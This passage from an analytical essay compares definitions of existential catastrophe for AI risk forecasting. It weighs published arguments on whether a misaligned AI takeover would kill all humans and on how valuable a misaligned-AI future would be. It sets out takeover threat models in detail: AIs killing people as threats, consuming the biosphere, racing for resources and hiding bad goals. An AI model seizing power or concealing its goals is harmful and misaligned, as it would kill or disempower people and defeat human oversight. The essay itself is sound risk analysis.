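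On the same numbers, stagnation would give people alive today 40 years of life out of a possible 1,400, or about 3%. With t at 0.1, stagnation is therefore an existential catastrophe on the aligned-AI baseline, even if future generations count for nothing. This answers the objection in *Existential risk is badly named*, provided aligned AI would extend life that much.

But this answer is sensitive to how many years superintelligence adds and whether future years are discounted. In another case Bostrom considers, superintelligence adds only 20 years, and stagnation keeps two-thirds of the value. With constant death rates and Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years of expected life under stagnation are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years in the aligned future are worth about 33. Stagnation then keeps more than half of the aligned future's value, so it isn't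 a catastrophe even if t is 0.5.

Putting existing people first can also reverse the ranking of futures. The table compares four of them. The middle column gives total value in ordinary human lifetimes, and the right-hand column gives the average number of years people alive today have left. The one-millionth in the third row is an invented figure.

| Future | Total value, in lifetimes | Years left for people alive today |
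|---|---|---|
| Technology stagnates for a billion years | about 10<sup>17</sup> | 40 |
| AI takes over, gives people on Earth excellent medicine and wastes the rest of the universe | about 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,400 |
| AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation one-millionth as valuable as the aligned one | 10<sup>52</sup> | 0 |
| Aligned AI | 10<sup>58</sup> | 1,400 |

By total value, the future in which AI kills everyone is 10<sup>35</sup> times as good as stagnation. For people alive today, it is the worst of the four. The future in which AI wastes the universe is no better than stagnation by total value, but it gives existing people as many years as aligned AI would. (They might still mind having no power, which a count of years leaves out.)

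Two forecasters who use the same baseline could therefore still disagree about whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, because they may not agree on whose lives the baseline measures. This could happen under the aligned-AI baseline with the takeover that leaves people healthy, and under the stagnation baseline with the one that kills everybody.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the choice of definition affects an estimate. A forecaster thinks that, given AGI, people have a 20% chance of losing control of it. She divides that 20% among four outcomes:

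- Extinction has a 40% chance if people lose control, which is 8% overall.
- Dystopia for the survivors has a 10% chance, which is 2% overall.
- A future in which humans are comfortable but powerless, while AI puts the cosmos to nearly worthless use, has a 30% chance, which is 6% overall.
- An AI-run future with much value has a 20% chance, which is 4% overall.

To apply the test, suppose aligned AI is worth 100, stagnation 1, extinction 0, the dystopia −5, the comfortable future 1 and the valuable AI-run future 45. If t is 0.1, the line is at 0.1 on the stagnation baseline and 10 on the aligned-AI baseline.

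Her probability of existential catastrophe is 8% under the extinction definition. It rises to 10% on the stagnation baseline, which adds the dystopia, and to 16% on the aligned-AI baseline, which also adds the comfortable future. If any shortfall from the aligned future counts (t = 1), the valuable AI-run future is a catastrophe too, and her estimate is the full 20%.

A second forecaster agrees that the chance of losing control is 20% but thinks that AI systems would probably leave people alone. If control is lost, he gives the same four outcomes chances of 5%, 5%, 70% and 20%, or 1%, 1%, 14% and 4% overall.

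| What counts as a catastrophe | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 8% | 1% |
| Much worse than stagnation | 10% | 2% |
| Much worse than aligned AI | 16% | 16% |
| Any shortfall from aligned AI | 20% | 20% |

Switching from the extinction definition to the aligned-AI baseline doubles the first forecaster's estimate but multiplies the second's by 16. The second increase is larger because that forecaster moved most of the probability of extinction and dystopia into the comfortable future, the only outcome the two baselines treat differently. The more likely someone thinks it is that people will survive without power in a largely wasted universe, the more their estimate depends on the definition.

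The two forecasters agree only about whether AI can be controlled, and one thinks extinction is eight times as likely as the other does. If they published only their estimates on the aligned-AI baseline, they would seem to agree completely. Publishing only their extinction estimates would make them seem to disagree about control.

In these figures, stagnation is worth 1% of the aligned future. If value is proportional to the number of lives, stagnation is worth almost nothing, and the second row of the table can change. Suppose that an AI kills everyone and then creates one-billionth of the value of the aligned future. Extinction is then much better than stagnation, so the first forecaster's estimate on the stagnation baseline falls from 10% to 2%, which is below her estimate for extinction alone. If the AI in the dystopia also creates that much value elsewhere, that value outweighs the survivors'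 misery, and her estimate falls to zero.

Giving priority to people alive today changes the third row instead. If the AI gives its comfortable, powerless humans another 1,400 healthy years, they live as long as they would have with aligned AI, so that future is no longer a catastrophe when judged by years of healthy life alone. The first forecaster's estimate on the aligned-AI baseline then falls from 16% to 10%, and the second's from 16% to 2%.

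### How much has to be lost?

In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for existential catastrophe vague, but says that after one "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". This includes the complete destruction of our potential, as in extinction, and its nearly complete destruction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation where some very minor kinds of flourishing are still possible or there is a remote chance of recovery.

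The two conditions in Ord's sentence suggest different thresholds. Humanity has lost "the greater part" of its potential once more than half is gone, but a 60% loss would leave 40%, which nobody would call "very little". A future has to meet both conditions, so the second, stricter one sets the threshold. It seems to require a loss of something like 90% or more, though Ord doesn't say so.

Michael Aird, who wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, worried that readers might take "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" to mean complete destruction. He prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of that potential. If humanity loses some of its potential but not the vast majority, he calls the event a "non-existential trajectory change", where a trajectory change is a lasting change in the course of civilisation. One commenter thought Ord's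 definition was better without the extra words.

Greaves accepts a vague threshold, saying that any number for "a large fraction" would be somewhat arbitrary because the concept itself is. That is reasonable for a philosophical concept, but vagueness is more of a problem in a forecasting question, where two people may give different probabilities because they have different numbers in mind. For example, when Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on AI risk, he asked about a future with "drastically less" value than it could have had, without specifying how much less.

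Whether the vagueness matters depends on how a forecaster distributes probability across outcomes. In the invented example, no outcome has a value between 1 and 45, so on the aligned-AI baseline the estimate is 16% for any t above 0.01 and up to 0.45. A forecaster who requires a loss of 60% gets the same estimate as one who requires a loss of 95%. Someone who expects AGI to produce either a superb future or a nearly worthless one can ignore the exact threshold.

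It matters much more for someone who expects middling futures. If t is 0.5, the line on the aligned-AI baseline rises to 50, so the AI-run future worth 45 becomes an existential catastrophe and the first forecaster's estimate rises from 16% to 20%. On Greaves's baseline, the same future is not an existential catastrophe, because it falls just above the line. If every future in which people keep control is worth 100, the expected value of the future given AGI is about 82, which puts the line at 41.

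A high threshold has the advantage of keeping the word "existential" for losses about as bad as extinction. The case for a lower one is that nothing special seems to happen when the loss reaches 90% of the future's value. There is a practical reason to distinguish a disaster that kills 90% of people from one that kills 40%, because the first is much more likely to make civilisation collapse for good. It is harder to find a similar reason to distinguish permanent losses of 90% and 40% of the future's value, apart from their size.

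Any threshold based on the share of value lost will also exclude some losses that are enormous in absolute terms. If the reachable universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> lives, losing 0.1% of its value means losing the equivalent of 10<sup>55</sup> lives, about 10<sup>38</sup> times as many as Earth would support in a billion years. No one who follows Ord would call this loss an existential catastrophe, because 99.9% of humanity's potential would remain. Aird accepts this kind of result but adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

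## If humans lose control, do they die?

Forecasters would count AI takeovers in much the same way under the extinction definition and the aligned-AI baseline unless people might survive a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, expect a takeover to kill everyone. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who also research AI risk, think a takeover could easily kill billions of people but might well leave survivors.

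A takeover could kill everyone, kill most people, or leave most people alive under AI rule. Only the first counts under the extinction definition. A takeover that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, so it wouldn't count.

### The argument for extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons to think that a superintelligent AI completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life would kill everyone, even without hating them.

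One reason an AI might kill humans is that they are a threat to it. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second AI could rival the first even if people couldn't. Soares thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill people than to monitor them all forever while they tried to evade it.

Humans also use resources, and their bodies and the rest of the biosphere contain energy and matter. Soares argues that an AI could mine asteroids and use Earth's resources too, and that an indifferent AI would consume the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

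Ten days of sunlight is little energy for an AI that will have the whole Sun, but it is valuable because it comes early. Distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts colonising space sooner can reach a few more of them.

Finally, an AI's industrial expansion could kill humans. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, Earth would freeze. Earth might become too hot long before that. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that waste products and heat from self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Christiano considers damage to the climate a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

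The threat argument gives an AI a reason to disarm humanity, but not to kill everyone, because a few thousand survivors without computers wouldn't build a rival AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and may adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive. Industrial expansion explains this better than war does, because it could make the air unbreathable everywhere.

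Yudkowsky and Soares developed their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their comparisons is with orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people wish orangutans well, but humans destroy their habitat because they want the land. In his post, Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars.

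These comparisons support a prediction of mass death better than one of extinction, because orangutans and horses still exist. Soares accepts that horses have survived and explains that some people enjoy having them around. He says that an AI that felt the same way about humans would spare them, but that nobody knows how to build one.

### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the argument, made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and an AI with a Dyson sphere would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would refuse even though he could easily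 afford it.

Humans might try to trade with the AI for sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but notes that the law assumes both sides continue to exist. The AI would do better to take the sunlight if it could produce more with it than humans could offer in return, just as a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live.

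Commenters objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given about $100 million to charity. Another said that he turns strangers down because he couldn't give $77 to everybody, which would in fact cost over $600 billion. The AI would only have to spare one Earth, and humans would be asking to keep something they already have.

Yudkowsky's point is narrower than these objections assume. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, but Arnault's wealth alone doesn't make him want it. In the same way, the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare anyone. An AI that did want people alive wouldn't need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is a good answer to people who expect an AI to spare us because the solar system is large, but it doesn't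 show that an AI wouldn't want people alive.

### What would it cost to spare people?

In a reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on minor goals, such as preserving the environment and honouring gods they doubt exist.

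Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter would use fewer resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore choose a kind of survival that few of them would want.

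A tiny share of the universe can still be a lot to give up. A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. But if the delay needed to spare them put a single galaxy of 100 billion stars out of reach, it would lose 10<sup>14</sup> points, over 12,000 times as much, so it would kill everyone even though it cares about each person.

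An AI that cares slightly about human survival would keep humans alive only if it values their survival more than what it gives up to do so. That could happen if each extra galaxy matters less to an AI that already has billions of them, or if the AI sets aside a share of its resources for human survival. Christiano's comparison with human spending assumes something like this.

Greenblatt gives other reasons why an AI's slight concern for humans might not keep them alive. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to it, much as human organisations tend to neglect goals that would take very little effort but are mostly unrelated to their other work. He thinks impatience would also make takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant future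 and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

### Would an AI care at all?

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. AI systems seem likely to acquire messy preferences, and he knows of no plausible account of their psychology that would let anyone be confident they won't care. He could see putting the chance that they care a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

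In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need only a tiny amount of concern to spare humanity. But he thinks that small amount is as hard to achieve as full concern, just as running Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

The analogy works if caring about people requires the AI to understand in detail what is good for them, but it is less convincing if the AI only needs to be reluctant to kill people who already exist. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no interest in creating humans, but it would leave existing ones alone.

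Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them there, and the first people to master the simulation would become permanent dictators.

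Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and they doubt that even a small population of happy humans would survive. The examples strongly support the claim that slight concern wouldn't give people good lives. They are weaker evidence for extinction, since someone survives in most of them.

### Trade and caution

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if it expected someone else to reward it. Aliens it met later might trade resources for living humans or stored copies of human minds. Christiano and Greenblatt also consider acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each predicts what the other would do and acts as if they had made a deal. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AI might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and give resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that suspected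 it was in one of these simulations would have a reason to spare people.

A superintelligence might also spare humans to protect its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that sparing them would take few resources and would show other superintelligences that it was a trustworthy partner. Another replied that humans would be like rocks to a superintelligence, unable to negotiate. If other superintelligences saw humans that way too, they would have no reason to object if humans were killed.

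Soares says that one version of this reasoning, evidential cooperation, has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely, but he finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt's sceptical reader points out that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, since aliens who were merely kind might be just as satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else. He gives a 5–10% chance that aliens would provide the motive, and about 1% each to preferences from training and to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse. Overall, he puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

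### Deaths during the takeover

Estimates of how few resources an AI would need to spare people assume that the AI is already secure. While it is still fighting for power, it might have much stronger reasons to kill. Christiano suggests that a relatively weak AI might threaten people and carry out the threats, or might kill them because it has no other reliable way to stop them resisting.

AI systems might also fight one another. Expanding a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available, but it could give one AI a much larger share than its rivals. Christiano considers this competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

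If Soares is right about this, one of the main dangers on Christiano's list largely disappears. A dominant AI would also have less reason to treat humans as a threat. Someone replying to him argued that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little more than the resources needed to keep that person alive. Soares's case for extinction then has to rest mostly on the AI's indifference.

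### How Greenblatt reached his numbers

Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation. The second figure is an average over possible outcomes. An even chance of killing everyone or no one would give 50%, and so would the certain death of half the population. He calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" and the topic very speculative.

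He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or through trade, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The chance that people survive for this reason is then:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Greenblatt rounds this to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motivation, which he defines as more than one part in a thousand. A large motivation would probably overcome the obstacles that a small one can't, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which reduces the risk a little more. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

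AIs might also actively want to kill people, for instance because training gave them strange preferences about humans. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it a 4% chance of causing extinction. For the takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects about 25% of people to die and gives a 5% chance that everyone does. Adding up the three causes gives:

0.15 + 0.04 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23

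He puts the total at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

The fighting therefore causes many deaths but adds little to the risk of extinction, most of which comes from industrial expansion. This is consistent with killing most people being much easier than killing everyone.

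Greenblatt's estimate depends more on the 85% chance of any motivation than on anything else. If that chance is more like 12%, as the sceptical reader thinks, the chance that the motivation exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%. With the rest of the model unchanged, Greenblatt would then expect industrial expansion to kill a large fraction of humanity in almost every takeover. No experiment supports either the 85% or the 12%, and Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for the motivation in detail.

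He has also revised his own estimates. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the comment to say that better estimates were perhaps 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. This implies a chance of extinction of 20% or less, since extinction can't be more likely than the death of more than 99% of people.

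### When has a person died?

Some of these differences may come from what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will or changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He counts people who agree to be uploaded as alive. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover.

Suppose an AI lets everyone live out a natural lifespan but prevents them from having children. This seems to count as extinction under the definition in Greenblatt's post, since the takeover would result in everyone being dead within 300 years. But his earlier comment excluded cases in which an AI lets people live a normal lifespan and then doesn't continue human civilisation.

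Soares has a similarly broad idea of death. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but if it replaced humanity with an "optimized" imitation, he would say it had killed us. Someone who counted those beings as human could agree with him about what the AI would do and still give a lower probability of extinction.

### The range of estimates

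MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This isn't conditional on takeover. But if extinction happens only through takeover, the chance of extinction given takeover must be at least as high, because:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

MIRI's P(extinction given takeover) must also be above 90%, since P(takeover) can't be more than 1. Estimates run from about 20–25% for Greenblatt to more than 90% for MIRI. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is more like 50% than 99%, but billions of deaths need not mean extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in 2026, deliberately gives no probability.

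Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AI takeover, given AGI, at 20%. If one accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover and the other accepts 90%, their estimates of extinction through takeover are 5% and 18%. If they counted every takeover as an existential catastrophe, both would put the risk of existential catastrophe through takeover at 20%.

Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should usually change what people do about AI risk. Christiano agrees, saying that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. But Carl Shulman, who broadly shares Christiano's view, objected to treating the question as unimportant when warning the public. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the resources of the reachable universe. He said it would be deceptive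 to tell them they will almost certainly die without good reason to believe it. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and said he expected something he would squarely call death. He also doubted that, on reflection, most people would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

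## How good or bad would a future run by misaligned AI be?

After an AI takeover, the AI decides what happens to the rest of the reachable universe, whether or not people survive. So under any definition of existential catastrophe based on value, whether the takeover counts as one depends heavily on how far the AI's goals are from good ones.

### How misaligned does an AI have to be?

By the usual definitions, almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Nobody expects such a small misalignment to end civilisation, so an argument that misaligned AI would disempower humanity needs a stronger notion of misalignment.

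Thorstad suggests two ways an AI's values could lead it to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives significantly less weight than it should to the badness of disempowering humans. Suppose disempowerment ought to count as a loss of a million points. An AI that counts it as a loss of 100 would disempower humanity for a gain of 101. In "rapid swamping", the AI may count the full million, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. If it counts each paperclip as a gain of one point, it would disempower humanity to make two million of them.

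Thorstad doubts that misalignment will go this far. He accepts that training produces errors, such as a game-playing AI that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. But many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits was far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

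This counts against stories where a superintelligence causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI wants, because a system can know the right answer without caring about it. Thorstad himself mentions that an AI with bad goals might have a reason to hide them.

Even an AI with one of these severe faults might not create a bad future. An AI that gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering people could otherwise have decent goals. It might push people aside and then fill the galaxies with flourishing lives, while making slightly too much of something it overvalues, such as green tea. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument that AI will disempower humanity and still deny that this would be a catastrophe. Thorstad lists several grounds for denying it, including that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous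 than humans.

### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith needs to rule this out to defend his sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives this premise a 95% probability, but he discusses it only briefly and concedes that disempowerment would be much less bad if the future the AI created were likely to be good.

Carlsmith finds implausible one reason for optimism, the idea that very intelligent systems might converge on similar goals, perhaps because they would discover what is right and want to do it. If a program designed to lose at chess became more intelligent, it would get better at losing. It wouldn't conclude that it should try to win instead, or reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

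The example shows that an AI can understand morality without being motivated by it, but not that the AI systems people build will have goals as arbitrary as losing at chess. Carlsmith allows, in a footnote crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence might be compatible in principle with almost any goal and still tend to go with certain goals in practice.

AI systems might also converge because cooperation benefits them, and some might even modify themselves to become better partners. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate but isn't reassured. Plenty of intelligent, strategic humans have committed atrocities. The benefits of being nice to someone also depend on how much power that person has, so AI systems could cooperate very well with one another while leaving humans out.

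He mentions other reasons for optimism without examining them: the AI systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, have their preferences satisfied or be partly aligned. These seem more promising than convergence because none of them requires an AI to discover the true morality. For example, a conscious AI with strange goals might still have a life worth living.

Carlsmith stresses that he means *unintentional* disempowerment. Sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and some of them may have just claims to political rights. But he wants people to choose that path knowing what they are doing, and he says we currently have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

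This is a strong reason to avoid losing control, because people can hand over power later but can't take it back once they have lost it. It is a weaker reason to call the result a catastrophe. Suppose an AI seized power and happened to build exactly the future that people would have chosen after a thousand years of thought. Under the earlier test, a future is a catastrophe only if its value falls below t × b, so this one would not count unless choosing the future is itself a large part of what makes it valuable.

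The baseline also depends on whether AI systems matter morally. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create systems that do, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being threatened by them. A future with aligned AI could contain vast numbers of obedient systems whose treatment is indefensible. That would lower b and make a misaligned future less bad by comparison. Carlsmith hopes that alignment would help, since it is better for an AI to want to do what people ask than for people to force it.

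### Which AI would make a good successor?

In 2018, Christiano asked how happy people should be if AI systems that don't share human goals spread through the universe and achieve their own. He was mostly concerned with what happens to other stars and galaxies, and much less with the fate of people on Earth.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to bring a future worth at least 90. This standard is so demanding that a future could fall well short of it and still be far from a catastrophe.

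Christiano thinks people confuse whether an AI deserves moral concern with whether its preferences are good. Humans might owe a conscious AI decent treatment without having any reason to want it to run the universe. Optimists tend to compare AI systems to children, who grow up with values that differ from their parents' but are still worth having. Christiano thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its own strange equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

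Nevertheless, he argues that some unaligned AI would be a good successor. In his example, people simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then show its inhabitants the real world and hand over control. Nobody has aligned these beings with human goals, but they came about in much the same way as humans did, and humans in their position would hope for the same generosity.

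Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. The example shows that an unaligned AI *could* be a good successor, but it is little evidence about the AIs that companies are likely to produce. One commenter wondered whether the simulated civilisation counts as unaligned at all, since we like it mainly because we expect it to share many of our values.

If forced to guess, Christiano would say that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it. He was very uncertain, and thought that more reflection could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

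The 25% figure is an average, so a forecaster also has to consider how value is spread across possible misaligned futures. With t at 0.1, none of these futures would be a catastrophe if each were worth 25%, but three-quarters would be if a quarter were worth 100% and the rest nothing. With t at 0.5, all of the futures in the first case would be catastrophes, and still three-quarters in the second.

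### Are humans any better?

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the comparison with PepsiCo and is more sympathetic to the AI. Barnett argues, in part, that people are too optimistic when they imagine that humans who keep control will fill the universe with happy beings. Very few people are total utilitarians or strongly want to do this. When people do create large numbers of conscious beings, it is mostly for some other purpose, such as eating them. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

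Barnett also thinks that a future run by misaligned AI would be better than most people assume. Even AI systems that wanted only to make paperclips might enjoy making them. A human's desire for a luxury watch doesn't seem much nobler to him than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either desire might be good for a conscious being. He expects AI systems' goals to resemble ours without matching them exactly, because systems that learn from human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable.

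Barnett uses octopuses to argue that the AI systems may be conscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm, yet many people believe both are conscious. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Barnett tentatively concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work on alignment is about as likely to make the future worse as better.

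His argument narrows the gap between the two futures by lowering the value of the one with aligned AI and raising the value of the one with misaligned AI. If both would realistically be worth 20 out of a possible 100, losing control isn't a catastrophe on the aligned-AI baseline. But if the baseline is the best future that people *could* bring about with aligned AI and t is 0.5, both futures count as catastrophes, including the one with aligned AI.

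The comparison with ordinary people is useful, but it gives too little weight to the minority who would deliberately try to do good. Suppose that in the aligned future, 1% of resources go to people who want to create the best lives they can, and that they produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as ordinary consumption does. That 1% would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. A misaligned future in which AI systems used all resources for ordinary consumption would then be worth only about 9% of the aligned one, just below the threshold if t is 0.1. Both numbers are invented, and some AI systems might be altruists too, but the example shows that a small minority could produce most of the aligned future's welfare even if most people aren't utilitarians.

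In the discussion of his own argument, Christiano said that if an AI wants some objects to exist, and they happen to be conscious and have pleasant experiences, he still wouldn't expect a significant amount of value, because nobody would be optimising for it. Barnett relies partly on this kind of accidental welfare. When a commenter suggested that his case rested on the experiences of the AI systems that do the work, Barnett first agreed, then took that back and said he had no strong opinion about where most of the value would come from.

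It is also unclear whether an AI with roughly human goals would create a mostly good future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors, which would make a near-ideal future fragile. For example, if ten factors matter and a civilisation gets each of them 80% right, it achieves 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the possible value. An AI that was 80% aligned in every respect would therefore create a future barely good enough not to count as an existential catastrophe. People with aligned AI might not get everything right either.

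A commenter on Barnett's post objected that total utilitarians should support alignment even if he is right, because it leaves people the option of letting AI systems with inhuman goals spread through the universe if that turns out to be best. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special. Another commenter said that keeping the option is valuable only to the extent that whoever controls the resources would choose reasonably.

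### Soares's seven grades

Soares agrees with Barnett on a lot. He believes that machines can be people, he wants humanity to create minds with strange desires and joys, and he thinks the best futures would probably look unrecognisably alien. But he expects misaligned AI to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland with no value.

With Rob Bensinger's help, he sorted possible futures into seven grades. The right-hand column of the table gives his probabilities for a world in which humans somehow never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. He stated them as odds, which the table converts to percentages, and says all his numbers are rough and unstable.

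| Grade | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
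| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% |

Soares is highly confident that misaligned superintelligence would lead to an Unconscious Meh, such as a universe full of tiny, pointless molecular shapes. He thinks even a randomly chosen alien species would probably do much better, because evolution might have given it something in common with humans.

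"Stagnation" can describe very different futures. In Soares's scenario for unassisted humans, people never get superintelligence but do settle the stars, and he puts most of the probability on some kind of utopia. That is a far better baseline than a billion years on Earth with today's technology. Yet Soares also guesses that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than one with fully aligned superintelligence. If that is true even without alien interference, many of his Weak Utopias are worth less than a tenth of the aligned future, so they count as existential catastrophes on the aligned-AI baseline when t is 0.1.

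Soares's main disagreement with Barnett is about consciousness. He thinks it is a fairly accidental product of human evolution, and that a system can be extremely good at achieving its goals without feeling anything. He illustrates this with an imaginary time machine that performs a random sequence of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips and, if it isn't, goes back and tries another sequence. The machine would reliably fill the universe with paperclips without thinking or planning.

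The time machine example shows that powerful optimisation doesn't require consciousness in principle. It leaves open whether an AI that people could build, and that learned from billions of pages of human writing, would be conscious. Soares acknowledges that he hasn't set out the theory of consciousness on which his estimates depend. Barnett's octopus example is no more decisive, because octopus brains evolved under some of the same pressures as ours. Soares and Barnett are making opposite guesses about something nobody yet understands, and the value of a misaligned future may depend on it more than on anything else.

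Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Cosmopolitan value* treats the dispute as factual. According to the entry, people who welcome strange civilisations would be horrified by what a paperclip maximiser did with the universe if they really understood it, so the two sides differ in their predictions, not in how widely they extend their moral concern. This may be true of people who imagine that the AI will have something like friends and hobbies, but it isn't true of everyone. Barnett sees real value in a hypothetical universe of conscious paperclip maximisers that are happy with their work, while others would find that universe almost worthless even if they agreed on every fact about it.

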